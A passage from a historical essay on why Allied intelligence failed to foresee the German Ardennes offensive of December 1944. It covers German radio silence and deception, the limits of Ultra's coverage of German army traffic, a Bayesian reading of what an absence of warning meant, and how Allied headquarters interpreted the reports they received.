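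It is hard to say how much the deception added to what the Allies already believed. Deming finds overwhelming evidence that it fooled them. Cole thought its effect impossible to measure, because Allied staffs had their own reasons to expect the German reserves near Aachen. Rosengarten, First Army's Ultra representative, still believed in May 1945 that the Germans had used no cover plan at all. Jodl's order shows that he was mistaken, but his belief suggests that he never recognised the defensive explanation as a German deception. Cole's caution seems right, because the false explanation needed only to agree with what Allied officers already thought.

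### Whether the Germans knew about Ultra

In *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II*, Deutsch wrote that Hitler's radio ban had "unwittingly" cancelled out Ultra. He offered no evidence that it was unwitting, but the German records and post-war accounts support him.

The German precautions suggest that the planners did not know their cipher had been broken. The most direct evidence is Rundstedt's reason for ordering radio silence. He expected the Allies to notice his troop movements and wanted to deny them the details, which any listener with a direction finder might have gathered without breaking a cipher. The security rules also predated the plan. OKW's first security order for the offensive restated an order Hitler had issued in January 1940, and the planners copied their arrangements for moving artillery from the German offensive of March 1918. They guarded the telephone as strictly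 as the radio, and told generals to cover the red stripes on their trousers. Had they known the cipher was broken, they would more likely have concentrated on replacing it.

The false radio traffic does not prove that the Germans suspected the Allies were reading high-grade Enigma messages. The operators of the imaginary Twenty-Fifth Army put invented names into their messages, which made sense only if they thought the Allies might read some of them. But German signals officers knew from their own work that an enemy could often read simple field ciphers, and they may have expected the Allies to read only those. Transmitting at the right times would also have misled traffic analysts who could not read the messages.

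Albert Praun became chief of army and armed forces signals in 1944 and would have been among the first to hear of any serious doubt about the ciphers. In *German Radio Intelligence*, a history he wrote for the US Army after the war, he treated radio silence as normal practice before a major attack. The Allies had used it before their landings at Dieppe, in North Africa and in Normandy, and he thought that doing anything else in Normandy would have been a grave blunder. He also wrote that in the desert war the British "did not succeed in solving Rommel's codes". They had read many of Rommel's messages, including his plan for Medenine. If Praun was writing honestly, and he had little obvious reason not to, he still did not know this after the war.

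Praun also described how German listening stations checked whether the secret was safe. Before the attack, they picked up no sign that the Americans had noticed the preparations, and they could tell that the American line was weak and had no reserves behind it. This intelligence partly made up for the patrols Manteuffel had cancelled. Praun attributed the Americans' ignorance to the radio silence of the Fifth and Sixth Panzer Armies. He was simplifying, since the Sixth also sent false messages to draw attention to the north.

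The Germans most likely defeated Ultra by accident, with ordinary precautions against interception, direction finding, spies and careless talk. They tried to protect the plan from every Allied source, so they did not need to know which one was the best. Their measures hurt the Allies most where commanders depended on radio intelligence, but the Germans did not know how heavily the commanders depended on it.

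### What they failed to hide

According to the German records that Cole used, the railways carried troops equivalent to 66 divisions before the attack, too much traffic for any forest to conceal. On 30 November American pilots reported a sharp rise in rail movement west of the Rhine, as well as hospital trains and flatcars loaded with Tiger tanks. The tanks were on a line through Euskirchen that ran north-west toward the fighting on the Roer but had a branch south into the Eifel. The pilots had seen real preparations for the offensive, but the sightings fitted the Germans' false explanation equally well.

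The German air force was another weak point in the secrecy. Hitler had promised up to 1,500 fighters for the offensive, and air force units had to move west to support it. Deutsch notes that careless air force messages could give away operations that the army itself had kept quiet about. Codebreakers read some of the air force and railway signals from these weeks, so Rundstedt's silence did not cut Ultra off completely.

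Some German officers talked too. In the second week of November, hidden microphones in a British prison camp recorded General Heinrich Eberbach repeating what Knut Eberding, a newly captured general, had said about a coming offensive in the west. According to the blog johnshaplin (2019), Eberding spoke of 46 divisions. OKW's original plan had 38, so he had probably heard a rumour rather than seen the plan, but he was right that an offensive was coming. By then a deserter had also told the Allies that the panzer units refitting in Westphalia belonged to a new Sixth Panzer Army.

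Manteuffel had tried to limit what deserters could reveal by keeping his assault troops in the front line only briefly before they attacked, which left them little time to desert. On 15 December the Americans captured four Germans who said that a big attack was coming, perhaps within a day or two. They captured at least three of them after six in the evening, less than twelve hours before the German guns opened fire.

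## What the decrypts showed, what they missed and what the silence meant

In the autumn of 1944 Allied codebreakers learned from Ultra and Magic decrypts that Hitler meant to attack in the west, that a new panzer army was refitting and moving toward the front, and that the German air force was gathering fighters there. They never found an army order that named the place, date or objective of the attack, because couriers carried those orders. How much that absence meant depended on how much German army traffic the codebreakers were reading, which in November was very little.

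### The main decrypts

Van Doren lists 29 German messages, or groups of messages, from 18 September to 15 December that he thinks contradicted a purely defensive plan. He took them from Bennett's book *Ultra in the West* and added the reports of Hiroshi Oshima, Japan's ambassador in Berlin. These are the most important:

| Date in 1944 | Message | What it supported | When the Allies read it |
|---|---|---|---|
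| 4 September | Oshima reports Hitler's plan for a large offensive in the west in early November | Hitler intended to attack | 8 September |
| 18 September | An SS headquarters assigns four panzer divisions to the new Sixth Panzer Army for refitting | The Germans were building an armoured reserve | Not given |
| 5 October | The full refit programme for German forces in the west | The reserve was large | 20 October |
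| 3 and 10 November | Railway messages about troop trains and the Sixth Panzer Army's move across the Rhine | The reserve was moving toward the front | Not given |
| 15 November | Oshima reports that Joachim von Ribbentrop, the foreign minister, still expects an offensive in the west | Hitler had not changed his mind | Summary 20 November, full text 23 November |
| 16 and 23 November | Air force messages about the *Jägeraufmarsch*, a concentration of fighters | A large air operation was coming | Not given |
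| From 24 November | Army Group B, Model's command, asks for photographs of the Ardennes and then of the Meuse crossings | The army was interested in the ground behind the Ardennes front | Not given |
| 2 December | Requests for fighter cover over twelve formations moving through the Moselle valley | Troops were gathering well south of Cologne | Not given |
| 10 December | A fighter corps message mentions that SS formations are keeping radio silence | The panzer divisions were hiding something, perhaps an attack | Not given |

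Van Doren does not say how long the codebreakers took over most of these messages. Harry Hinsley found in the British official history of wartime intelligence that some took days, according to *Records and Memory* (2025), a blog post by siginthistorian, a former historian of Bletchley Park's successor, GCHQ. A two-week delay, as with the refit programme, did little harm in October but would have made a message useless as a warning in the second week of December.

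Oshima's reports were the clearest evidence of what Hitler wanted. On 4 September Hitler told him that Army Group G, in the south, would first counterattack to stabilise the front. Once he had rebuilt the air force and raised a new army of more than a million men, he would open a large offensive in the west. When Oshima asked for a date, Hitler said "at the beginning of November". But early November passed without an offensive. On 15 November Ribbentrop told Oshima that the plan stood but that nobody had settled the timing or the method. Hitler had already decided to attack through the Ardennes, so Ribbentrop either did not know this or was withholding it.

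Oshima suggested that Germany might do better to wear the Allies down, and Ribbentrop answered that Hitler did not believe he could win by defence alone. In a message of 21 November, which the Allies had read by the 24th, Oshima wrote that he thought Germany's chance might come after it had beaten off the current Allied offensive. That was a good guess, but none of his reports mentioned the Ardennes, and the date that had already passed gave a sceptical reader some reason to dismiss the rest as talk.

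The messages about the Sixth Panzer Army were more concrete. By 25 September the Allies knew where its divisions were resting, and by late October they knew that Hitler had personally ordered its refit and that the army answered directly to the high command. Its commander was Sepp Dietrich, an early Nazi with a reputation as a hard-driving general. Bennett thought his appointment was a clear sign that the army would attack. But the Germans would also have wanted fresh divisions and an aggressive general to counterattack an Allied breakthrough, which was their cover story for the army.

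Railway officials revealed a good deal in their messages about where the troops were going. On 3 November they mentioned 41 trains for the 352nd Volksgrenadier (infantry) Division and 28 for another formation, in the areas of the Fifth Panzer and Seventh Armies. A week later they mentioned that the Sixth Panzer Army's headquarters was crossing the Rhine, and the transport office complained that the army's divisions were running 12 to 36 hours late.

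From 5 November Army Group B also asked for fighters to protect trains unloading around Cologne. Some thirty similar requests followed over the next 45 days, and the places named shifted south until they lay directly east of the Ardennes. That shift might have suggested the direction of the attack, but the 45 days ran to 20 December, so some of the requests may have come too late to warn anyone. The Moselle requests of 2 December were early enough. They covered the Führer Escort Brigade, an enlarged version of Hitler's personal guard. Bennett thought the brigade could only have come west to attack. On the same day the high command ordered 1,000 trucks from Italy to the Sixth Panzer Army.

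The *Jägeraufmarsch* was harder to interpret. On 16 November the air force's ground organisation in the central Rhineland asked every airfield for daily reports on its readiness to receive fighters, and a week later the air force announced that the concentration was complete. In the last days before the attack, one fighter command there grew from 168 aircraft to 340 within a week, though only 164 were fit to fly. Van Doren argues that these fighters must have been there for an offensive because they protected neither German cities nor the troop trains. But Westphal had explained, in a message that reached Allied commands on 27 October, that the air force was preparing to bring in very strong fighter forces if the Allies launched large-scale attacks. Howe concludes that air force decrypts showed that an operation was being prepared but not where it would come, and gave no sign that the fighters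 would support ground troops.

The requests for aerial photographs came closest to revealing where the Germans would attack. On 24 November Army Group B urgently asked for reconnaissance of the area around Eupen and Malmédy and the line from Prüm to Houffalize. It repeated the request almost daily for three weeks. From 29 November it also asked every day for reconnaissance of the Meuse crossings between Liège and Givet. On 8 December the air force gave these missions to its new Arado 234 jets, although it also needed them to photograph ports and airfields. A defender might have wanted to watch the Meuse bridges for Allied reserves and supplies, but a defender worried about Cologne had less obvious reason to ask about Houffalize almost daily, since it lay behind a sector where the Americans were not preparing to attack.

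The Allies learned that the SS formations were observing radio silence from a message sent on 10 December by the German air force's II Fighter Corps. Van Doren calls radio silence a classic sign of an attack, and it was suspicious, but the Germans had also ordered silences that autumn merely to cover troop movements.

Together, these messages supported the idea that Hitler wanted to attack in the west with a strong armoured force, and a few pointed toward the Ardennes. They did not give the number of divisions assembling there, which Howe puts at about twenty, including five panzer divisions. He writes that the Allies did not suspect this force. He also thinks new cover names for the major German headquarters prevented analysts from drawing firm conclusions. Before Mortain, by contrast, Ultra had supplied the names of the attacking divisions and their first objective.

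British intelligence began reviewing the evidence while the battle was still being fought. On 28 December, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service sent the Director of Military Intelligence the *Report on indications of German December 1944 counter-offensive in Ardennes* (National Archives, 1944), which was drawn from Ultra. Bletchley Park sent its own review to Washington on 13 January 1945. According to Howe's summary, such reviews cleared the people who had interpreted the decrypts and identified some limits of Ultra itself. Bletchley was partly judging its own work, so its favourable judgment of the interpreters is weaker evidence than its admission that Ultra had limits.

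### Many signals, but few from the army

In his 1980 talk, Pogue said that before the attack "nothing was coming from Ultra". But Bennett counted more than 11,000 signals that Bletchley Park sent to commands between 1 October 1944 and 31 January 1945. About half concerned the western front, an average of 40 to 50 a day. Van Doren uses this count to reject Bradley's later complaint that Ultra had failed because the German army had switched to land lines.

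The last 47 of the 123 days in Bennett's average came after the attack began, when the Germans were using their radios far more. But the contradiction remains, because even if the daily number of signals doubled on 16 December, Bletchley would still have been sending roughly 32 a day about the western front before then. Earlier in the same talk, Pogue said more mildly that Ultra was not available "in mass" as it had been before.

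Pogue and Bennett can both be largely right because each German network had its own key. In November the codebreakers were still reading air force and railway messages, which supplied many of the signals. The German army in the west mainly used an Enigma key Bletchley called Bantam. The *Sixta History*, written by Bletchley's traffic analysts in the summer of 1945, records only three breaks of Bantam that month, in a passage reprinted by siginthistorian. If each break opened one day's messages, as was usual, the codebreakers read the army's main network on about one day in ten.

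The analysts blamed the low volume of traffic. With only a handful of messages, the codebreakers had few chances to guess the wording of one and so find the key, and little to read when they did find it. The radio silence began as a precaution against eavesdropping, but it also made the messages that German operators still had to send harder to decrypt.

The army therefore appeared in Ultra mainly when it needed something from another service, such as trains from the railways or fighter cover and photographs from the air force. Those requests probably reached the codebreakers through air force traffic. The army did not need to ask anyone for permission to attack, so the plan itself did not appear in the decrypts. A commander with a folder of forty signals could easily have thought that Ultra was working as well as ever. Many of the signals were about airfields and fuel, but the total did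 not show how few came from the army's own traffic.

The count also does not show a second loss. Until the autumn, traffic analysts had identified German radio stations by their call signs, the short groups of letters and figures that stations sent to identify themselves. They knew the system from a captured book and their own reconstruction. On 1 November 1944 the German army began assigning call signs at random. The Allies knew the change was coming but could do little about it. Howe describes how American units had to identify each network from small clues: a habit of procedure, a name mentioned in plain language, a careless operator who reused an old call sign, or a pattern in the choice of frequencies.

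Some German divisions, including the 10th SS Panzer and Panzer Lehr, soon fell into habits that gave them away. VIII Corps' own listening company near Houffalize identified several divisions and artillery commands in the West Wall and east of the Eifel. But the work had become slow. On 10 December, six days before the attack, signals intelligence officers from 12th Army Group and its armies met to pool their methods for dealing with the new call signs. They were still working out how to recover information that had been routine in October.

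Once the offensive began, German units had to switch from cables to radio, and army intelligence recovered quickly. On the fifth day, a decrypted message from a German air force headquarters described where each of the three attacking armies was to go next. Bletchley's methods had not changed much in a week, so the earlier gap came mainly from how little the Germans had been transmitting.

### What the traffic analysts noticed

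Traffic analysts did not need Bantam to see that something odd was happening. They followed what they called "stars", networks in which one control station worked with two or more outstations. Most German army networks took this form because it matched the chain of command. The *Sixta History* gives these dates:

- **13 October:** The Germans order radio silence in Army Group G's area while the Fifth Panzer Army moves north.
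- **From 6 November:** Traffic on the forward network in the west falls to almost nothing. On 9 November it carries one message.
- **7 to 10 November:** Army Group B's main supply and operational stars go off the air.
- **9 November:** A new order imposes silence on certain units already in position, and perhaps on every forward radio link in the west.
- **About 15 November:** One of Army Group B's operational stars starts up again.
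- **28 November:** A new star appears, belonging to the Sixth Panzer Army.
- **By about 1 December:** Army Group B's supply star and two more operational stars are active.

By the end of November the forward units were nearly silent, while the links between the armies and their higher headquarters were busier than usual. The analysts concluded, by their own account "in view of later events", that Army Group B had been trying out a new radio plan for the offensive. At the time, the new star networks could also have served a headquarters reorganising for defence.

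The orders of 13 October and 9 November confirm that at least part of the silence was deliberate. The quiet could also have had a simpler cause, since German units near their own border could use the telephone. But a gradual move to cables would probably have produced a gradual decline. The forward network and two of Army Group B's main stars went quiet within about five days of each other, which looks more like the result of an order. Looking back, the analysts thought the silences and low traffic were "to some extent" a sign that the Germans wanted to hide their plans.

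They recommended that intelligence staffs advising commanders know about any gaps in radio traffic or codebreaking that might make their information incomplete. A headquarters that received no decrypts about an attack needed to know whether Bletchley had read the German army's messages and found nothing, or had not read them at all. This was not obvious from the signals it received each day. Strict secrecy made it harder to tell, because each group of specialists knew little about how the group before it had produced its material.

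The traffic analysts who gave this advice had an interest in the matter. As siginthistorian points out, they ranked low at Bletchley, and their account has a touch of "not our fault". They also wrote after the surprise, when it was clear which signs had mattered. But their figures on the traffic and on Bantam do not depend on hindsight. Bletchley took the question seriously enough to keep a large collection of logs from Jaguar, an air force key, instead of destroying them after a few months as it normally would. Analysts wanted to study how air force communications had changed before the offensive so that they could recognise a similar build-up in future.

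Neil Webster, one of the writers of the *Sixta History*, later gave a more dramatic account. During the war he had worked in the Fusion Centre, where analysts combined decrypts with traffic analysis before the results went to Hut 3. He had written his memoir, *Cribs for Victory*, by 1984, without access to the files, and it was published in 2011. In it he remembered reading a message in December 1944 that set up a new star for all the armoured divisions, including some from the Russian front. The divisions were to keep silent except for occasional calls too brief for anyone to take a bearing. By his account, Allied listening stations tuned to the frequency and heard only occasional brief calls.

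According to Webster, the officers of his unit met to discuss whether to tell Hut 3 that this looked like preparation for a counteroffensive. He wanted to, but the group decided against it because they thought a report would cause a great fuss and they would look silly if they were wrong. The attack came a few days later. Peter Calvocoressi, who headed Hut 3's air section, told him afterwards not to feel too bad, since Hut 3 had already grown suspicious from the railway traffic and other signs. It had not told SHAEF because it thought drawing broad conclusions was SHAEF's job.

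The accounts are hard to reconcile. Calvocoressi's book, *Top Secret Ultra*, describes the announcement of the new network as valuable intelligence, as though Hut 3 had received it in time. Webster was sure that he had not told him. The passage in the *Sixta History*, which Webster helped write, mentions no such meeting and states that army decrypts had given no indication of the offensive. A message putting all the panzer divisions on one silent network would surely have counted as an indication.

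These versions can be reconciled. The statement about army decrypts follows from the November figure for Bantam, whereas Webster placed his message in December, and it may have come from another key. Or he may have been remembering the new star of 28 November and got the date slightly wrong. His story reflects badly on him and his colleagues, which is a reason to believe that some such meeting happened, and they were unlikely to confess to it in an official history. The details are less certain after forty years. Webster believed that the decision "cost lives", but siginthistorian finds this hard to accept, because the commands and service ministries did not much want Bletchley's interpretations anyway.

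Jay Von Werlhof, a traffic analyst with the American 114th Signal Radio Intelligence Company, told a similar story. He wrote in 2003 that his platoon had located eight German divisions between Monschau and Manderfeld by 14 December. Van Doren quotes his claim that their lieutenant refused to send in the platoon's combined report and map. The lieutenant did not want to embarrass the company by contradicting higher headquarters, whose order of battle showed only four divisions on a longer stretch of front and placed some of the others in Russia or in rest areas.

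Von Werlhof wrote almost sixty years later, and fixes on eight divisions are surprising when so many German units were under orders not to transmit. If his account is even broadly right, the lieutenant rejected new evidence because it contradicted the picture higher headquarters had drawn partly from Ultra. The lack of army decrypts would then have both left divisions off the map and made a correct report of them look like a mistake.

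### How much silence should count

By mid-December a reader of Ultra had received no order for an attack. That absence was evidence of a kind, and Bayes' rule shows how strong it was. The rule starts with an estimate of how likely an attack is, then adjusts it according to how much more often the observation occurs without an attack than before one:

P(attack | quiet) = P(quiet | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(quiet | attack) × P(attack) + P(quiet | no attack) × P(no attack)]

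Here "quiet" means that the source gives no warning, and the vertical bar means "given". The numbers that follow are illustrative, since nobody measured these probabilities in 1944.

Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an attack in the next few weeks at 10 per cent. Out of 1,000 such periods, 100 would bring an attack and 900 would not. Suppose also that the source gives warning of 90 per cent of attacks and is silent in 90 per cent of the periods without one. It would then be silent before 10 of the attacks and in 810 of the other periods. Only 10 of those 820 silent periods would end in an attack, so silence lowers the chance from 10 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. With a source this good, a commander could reasonably stop worrying.

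But the figure of 90 per cent came from earlier campaigns, in which German headquarters had used their radios freely. Suppose instead that an attacker has an even chance of hiding completely. The source then misses all 50 hidden attacks and, as before, a tenth of the other 50, so 55 quiet periods end in an attack. The chance that a quiet period ends in an attack is now 55 in 865, or about 6.4 per cent, so the same silence is only mildly reassuring.

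The Bantam figures suggest another version, in which the telltale message goes out on a single day and the codebreakers read the traffic from one day in ten. On the other nine days the source can give no warning, true or false. It would be quiet before 91 of the 100 attacks and in 891 of the 900 other periods.

| What the analyst assumes | Quiet before an attack (of 100) | Quiet with no attack (of 900) | Chance of attack after hearing nothing |
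|---|---|---|---|
| The source catches 90% of attacks | 10 | 810 | 1.2% |
| Half of all attackers hide completely | 55 | 810 | 6.4% |
| The codebreakers read one day in ten | 91 | 891 | 9.3% |
| Every attacker hides completely | 100 | 810 | 11% |

If the codebreakers read one day's traffic in ten, silence barely changes the analyst's estimate of the chance of an attack. If every attacker hides perfectly, silence raises that chance slightly, because the source sometimes gives false alarms in peaceful periods but a hidden attacker never triggers one. The rows use the same Ultra signals and differ only in the assumption about coverage, which is the information the *Sixta History* recommended giving to intelligence staffs.

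An order for radio silence is a different kind of evidence from an ordinary lack of decrypts, because the analyst has seen the Germans do something. Suppose the Germans issue such an order before 60 of the 100 attacks and in 180 of the 900 other periods, which makes it three times as likely before an attack as at other times. Of the 240 periods with an order, 60 end in an attack, so learning of an order raises the chance of an attack from 10 per cent to 25 per cent. The message of 10 December gave the Allies this kind of evidence about the SS formations.

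Units that have stopped transmitting produce no decrypts, whether they are about to attack or changing position. Once an analyst knows about the order, he learns very little more from those units' silence. Tripling the odds from the earlier 1.2 per cent would therefore be a mistake. It gives only about 3.6 per cent, because it still treats the silence as reassuring even though the order explains it.

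The factor of three is open to argument. The silence of 13 October had covered the transfer of an army, and Sixta's analysts also linked two day-long silences that autumn to the movement of formations. An analyst who remembered these cases might have judged a silence order only 1.5 times as likely before an attack as at other times, which gives about a 14 per cent chance of an attack. One who noticed that this order covered the only large armoured reserve in the west might have chosen a factor of ten, which gives about 53 per cent. Even the lower figure is more than ten times the 1.2 per cent that a reader would reach by assuming that Ultra still covered the German army as well as it had in Normandy.

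## How Allied headquarters interpreted the warnings

### Why a major offensive seemed impossible

By early December, Allied intelligence officers knew that Germany had a strong armoured reserve behind the western front. Most expected it to attack eventually, but few thought it could do more than delay the Allies. The Office of the Chief of Military History, in its foreword to Cole's volume, describes the same confidence among American soldiers, who after months of success believed that the Germans could no longer hit them hard. Allied headquarters based their own confidence on German shortages of fuel and men, Allied air power, and an assumption about who was running the German war in the west.

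Germany really was short of fuel. In November, Allied heavy bombers dropped 37,096 tons of bombs on German oil production. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee called the lack of oil Germany's greatest single weakness, according to the historian Antony Beevor in an account on the blog johnshaplin. The Allies also captured orders for German units to make drastic savings of petrol. *Battle of the Bulge* (Barth, 1993), a study for the US Army War College, adds that low-level German air force units complained of shortages almost daily in messages the Allies decrypted, and were cutting their flying hours.

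Analysts took the orders and complaints as proof that Germany had almost run out of fuel. According to a note in *The Winter Counteroffensives*, SHAEF later admitted that the Germans had been saving fuel for the attack. Squadrons would have run short in either case, so their complaints could not show whether the country lacked fuel or the high command was holding it back. Only information about the central stocks could have shown that. Dickson, First Army's G-2, had described the situation better on 12 November, when he wrote that the Germans probably had ample fuel for the moment but might find it hard to keep an offensive going. A shortage of that kind could make an offensive fail without preventing it from starting.

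The evidence on manpower was also mixed. The Germans facing First Army had merged ten worn-out infantry divisions into four and dissolved another. Barth mentions prisoners from "stomach battalions", made up of men who needed special diets, as another sign that Germany was running out of soldiers. But in mid-November SHAEF had noted a "truly colossal effort" to form or rebuild at least five panzer and five parachute divisions in two months. On 21 December Eisenhower wrote to Marshall that everyone had been astonished to see "Volkssturm" divisions attack. He meant the Volksgrenadier divisions, which were regular army infantry, whereas the Volkssturm was a home guard. His mistake may show how little he had expected of them.

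Commanders counted on their air forces to spot an attack coming and to destroy the panzers once they were in the open. 12th Army Group already had reason to doubt the first of these. On 27 October two German mobile divisions had attacked out of the Peel Marshes in the Netherlands and advanced five miles in two days. In an annex to their report of 17 November, which Van Doren quotes, Sibert's staff concluded from this attack that in the long nights and poor flying weather the Germans could gather two divisions and up to fifty tanks near the front "without any of our sources becoming aware of it". The staff also warned that the Germans could not be trusted to attack "according to the 'book'", since they had chosen a swamp for two of their best divisions. A major offensive would need far more than two divisions, but both conclusions applied to the Ardennes.

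The Allies also believed that Rundstedt was in charge. In the chapter that the Sons of Liberty Museum reproduces, Cole explains that they expected such a respected professional to save his reserves, counterattack at a sensible moment and then fall back to the Rhine. They were right about Rundstedt, as his objections to the Antwerp plan show, but Hitler was making the decisions. The October decrypts about the Sixth Panzer Army had already pointed to Hitler's personal control.

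Williams, Montgomery's intelligence chief, came close to seeing the danger. Pogue recalled that Williams thought the Allies could expect a surprise before Christmas if Hitler were running the war, but believed the cautious Rundstedt was running it. Williams began his next report "How wrong I was". Van Doren argues that the Germans' behaviour should have raised doubts about Rundstedt's role, because a cautious commander would hardly have lost so much ground and so many men while keeping his best armour idle.

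### The December estimates

Most headquarters issued written estimates weekly, and some issued them daily. Intelligence chiefs also briefed their commanders in person, but few people kept records of those meetings, so the written estimates are the best evidence of what each headquarters thought at the time.

| Headquarters and date | Where it expected German action | What it expected |
|---|---|---|
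| 21st Army Group, 3 December | Forward of Cologne and Bonn | Rundstedt would hold back his panzers until the Allies were well beyond the Roer, or until a sudden blow could ruin their winter plans |
| SHAEF, 7 December | Possibly the Ardennes | The armoured reserve might break through the overstretched VIII Corps |
| VIII Corps, 9 December | Its own front | The Germans wanted the sector to stay quiet |
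| Third Army, 10 December | Not specified; Aachen to Düren by 13 December | A spoiling attack, meant to upset the Allied offensive |
| First Army, 10 December | Between Roermond and Schleiden | An all-out counterattack after the Americans crossed the Roer |
| 12th Army Group, 12 December | The Roer front | A counterattack after the crossing, by an army that was wearing out |
| First Army, 15 December | Perhaps Aachen | A limited attack to raise morale at Christmas |

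None of these headquarters predicted that two panzer armies would attack through the Ardennes in mid-December. SHAEF came closest to predicting the place, but it treated the Ardennes as one possibility among several. On 10 December it reported that it had no news of the Sixth Panzer Army "beyond vague rumours". Van Doren lists one headquarters, the First Allied Airborne Army, that chose the Ardennes as the likely place in its summaries from 2 December onward. It had no troops in the line, and its prediction went unnoticed.

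In a summary of 21 November, the 12th Army Group staff described the danger well. They wrote that if German infantry and local reserves could stop the American offensive by themselves, the Sixth Panzer Army would be free for a major counteroffensive, and that the best moment for one would come when the American attack had spent its force. This condition had largely been met by 2 December, when the staff recorded that the Germans had contained the First and Ninth Armies without using any of their four SS panzer divisions, and that reinforcements had very recently begun to go farther south.

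Yet on 12 December the same headquarters wrote that it was "now certain" that attrition was sapping German strength, and that the German defences were thinner and more brittle than they looked on the map. Some of the certainty was a matter of style. Sibert thought nobody was reading his reports, so his staff had asked Major Ralph Ingersoll, a former journalist, to liven this one up. *The Winter Counteroffensives* reports that some of Sibert's officers later blamed Ingersoll for the sweeping language. He may have made the wording bolder, but many others held the same opinion. On 16 December, the day of the attack, 21st Army Group published an estimate that Germany could not mount a major offensive, and Bradley wrote after the war that he would have agreed.

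### What Estimate No. 37 predicted

After the battle, people most often cited First Army's Estimate No. 37, issued on 10 December, as the warning that commanders had ignored. Dickson was right about several important things:

- **The reserve:** The Germans had kept the Sixth Panzer Army out of the November fighting and were holding it west of the Rhine.
- **The scale:** Rundstedt was preparing to use every weapon he had to inflict as great a defeat as possible.
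- **The signs of an attack:** New prisoners were in high spirits and eager to return to the fight. A captured order called for soldiers who spoke "the American dialect" to report for special training under Otto Skorzeny, an SS officer who was to send men in American uniforms behind the lines.
- **The movement south:** Panzer Lehr, or part of it, and another armoured division were reported near Bitburg and Wittlich, opposite VIII Corps.

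He was wrong about where, when and why the Germans would attack. He placed the "focal point" between Roermond and Schleiden, a stretch that included part of the British front, all of the Ninth Army's and less than half of the First Army's, and ended just north of where the Germans attacked. He expected the attack once the main American forces had crossed the Roer, perhaps combined with a flood released from the dams. He thought the Germans wanted to restore the West Wall and keep the Allies from the Rhine, and he did not suggest that their objective was Antwerp. He even suggested that the Germans could take at least two infantry divisions from opposite VIII Corps to help defend the dams.

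Dickson's wording made the scale of the operation harder to judge. He called it both a "counterattack" and a "counteroffensive", although a counterattack is usually a limited blow by local reserves and a counteroffensive is an attempt to reverse a whole campaign. He also listed it as only one of four things the Germans could do. The others were to keep defending, to withdraw behind the Rhine, and to collapse or surrender.

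In 1952 Dickson told Pogue that his maps had pointed to the Ardennes, because half the air targets he had marked among the German armoured reserves lay south of Cologne. Pogue checked the map of 8 December, on which 26 of the 36 first-priority targets lay north of a line roughly dividing the Aachen front from the Ardennes. The map fitted Dickson's written prediction of an attack in the north better than it fitted his later account.

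By another account, Dickson changed his mind on the night of 14 December. After reports of reinforcements between Düren and Trier came in, he is supposed to have told Hodges, "It is the Ardennes!" Van Doren takes this story from a book by MacDonald. In Beevor's version, Sibert dismissed the idea as a hunch. Dickson may well have said it, but his report of 15 December does not support the story. It mentions prisoners who expected an attack between 17 and 25 December, but connects the rumours with a promise to recapture Aachen for Hitler by Christmas. Dickson then went on leave to Paris.

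Dickson's warnings were easier to dismiss because of his rivalry with Sibert and his reputation for reporting divisions in the west that other evidence placed on the eastern front. According to Van Doren's chronology, General Walter Bedell Smith, Eisenhower's chief of staff, told Sibert on 11 December to get Dickson straightened out. But even a reader who fully trusted Estimate No. 37 would have strengthened the Roer front, not the Ardennes.

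### New divisions in a quiet sector

Since September, both armies had used the Ardennes to rest tired divisions and train new ones, such as the American 106th. When new German divisions appeared opposite VIII Corps, American analysts assumed they were there to rest or train. Several earlier arrivals had moved on, and by December staffs regarded any new division as a "bird of passage", in Cole's phrase, on its way north or south.

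The 12th Army Group, VIII Corps and First Army all gave this explanation within about a week. They drew on much the same reports and read one another's summaries, so their agreement added little support for it. General Middleton, who commanded VIII Corps, apparently had doubts. According to Van Doren, he told the visiting commander of the Ninth Army on 5 December that the Germans were building up in front of him instead of rotating their divisions. Four days later, his own intelligence section wrote that the Germans were bringing divisions in for experience and then moving them elsewhere.

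To tell a rotation from a build-up, the staffs had to count departures as well as arrivals. Departures were harder to confirm, because a division that had left for another sector looked the same to Allied intelligence as one that had moved a few miles back into the forest and stopped using its radios. On 10 December a terrain expert at 12th Army Group suggested that the Germans were hiding a build-up in this way, by passing two divisions through the Eifel for every one they left there. Before the attack, VIII Corps had identified only four of the ten German divisions assembling opposite it, and the neighbouring 99th Division had identified only three of twelve.

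The Americans had also been trying to draw German divisions to the Ardennes, to help First Army's neighbours to the north and south. Middleton was ordered to fake the arrival of extra units, and did so early in December. Anyone who knew of this could have taken new German troops as a sign that the trick was working.

Air reconnaissance could have helped test the rotation theory. In the month before the attack, the group that supported First Army flew 361 missions and judged 242 successful. It flew 71 between 10 and 15 December, and bad weather grounded all American reconnaissance aircraft on only one of those days. But just three of the 71 covered the area opposite VIII Corps, all of them over Trier on 14 December. Divisions in the corps had asked for more, but their requests ranked below those from the Roer and the Saar, where the Allies were attacking. Commanders gave the sector few flights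 because they thought it was quiet, so they had less evidence that could have corrected them.

When pilots did report movement, analysts could make it fit the same theory. On 10 December SHAEF noted that troops were still moving toward the Eifel and commented that "the procession is not yet ended". SHAEF treated the Eifel as a stop on the way to somewhere else. Cole adds that the air and ground staffs had never settled who was responsible for first interpreting what pilots saw.

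### The reports that went no further

Troops at the front noticed much of the final German assembly. In six books on the offensive, Van Doren counted 24 front-line reports of attack preparations from 13 to 15 December. Four reached First Army, and one of those reached 12th Army Group. Cole, one of his sources, counted only seven significant reports in VIII Corps, but he also says four reached First Army and one reached 12th Army Group.

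The counts are useful but one-sided, because historians looked for reports that turned out to matter and nobody counted the false alarms that units had sent up in quieter weeks. If there were hundreds of false alarms, filtering was necessary, and the low share of reports that got through is weaker evidence of carelessness than what happened to individual reports.

- **Engines at night:** The 28th Division reported more vehicles than usual but explained that it had heard the same noise three weeks earlier, when one German unit relieved another.
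- **More engines:** In the inexperienced 106th Division, a regimental commander scolded his intelligence officer for describing the noise as "enemy movement".
- **Prisoners:** Three of the four Germans captured on 15 December seemed to be repeating familiar rumours, so their captors sent them off to prisoner-of-war cages. The fourth seemed more convincing but was on morphine, and the interrogators decided to question him again later.
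- **A civilian witness:** A woman named Elise Dele told the 28th Division on 14 December that the woods near Bitburg were full of German equipment. VIII Corps took her seriously and sent her to First Army, where she arrived on the 16th. First Army had already printed her story on the 14th, and noted that the bridging equipment she described could mean an attack.

The only report that reached 12th Army Group was about vehicle noise. The intelligence briefer mentioned it to Bradley's staff only on the morning of the attack, and suggested that the noise might come from a German division moving north. That explanation supported the belief that the Germans were rotating units.

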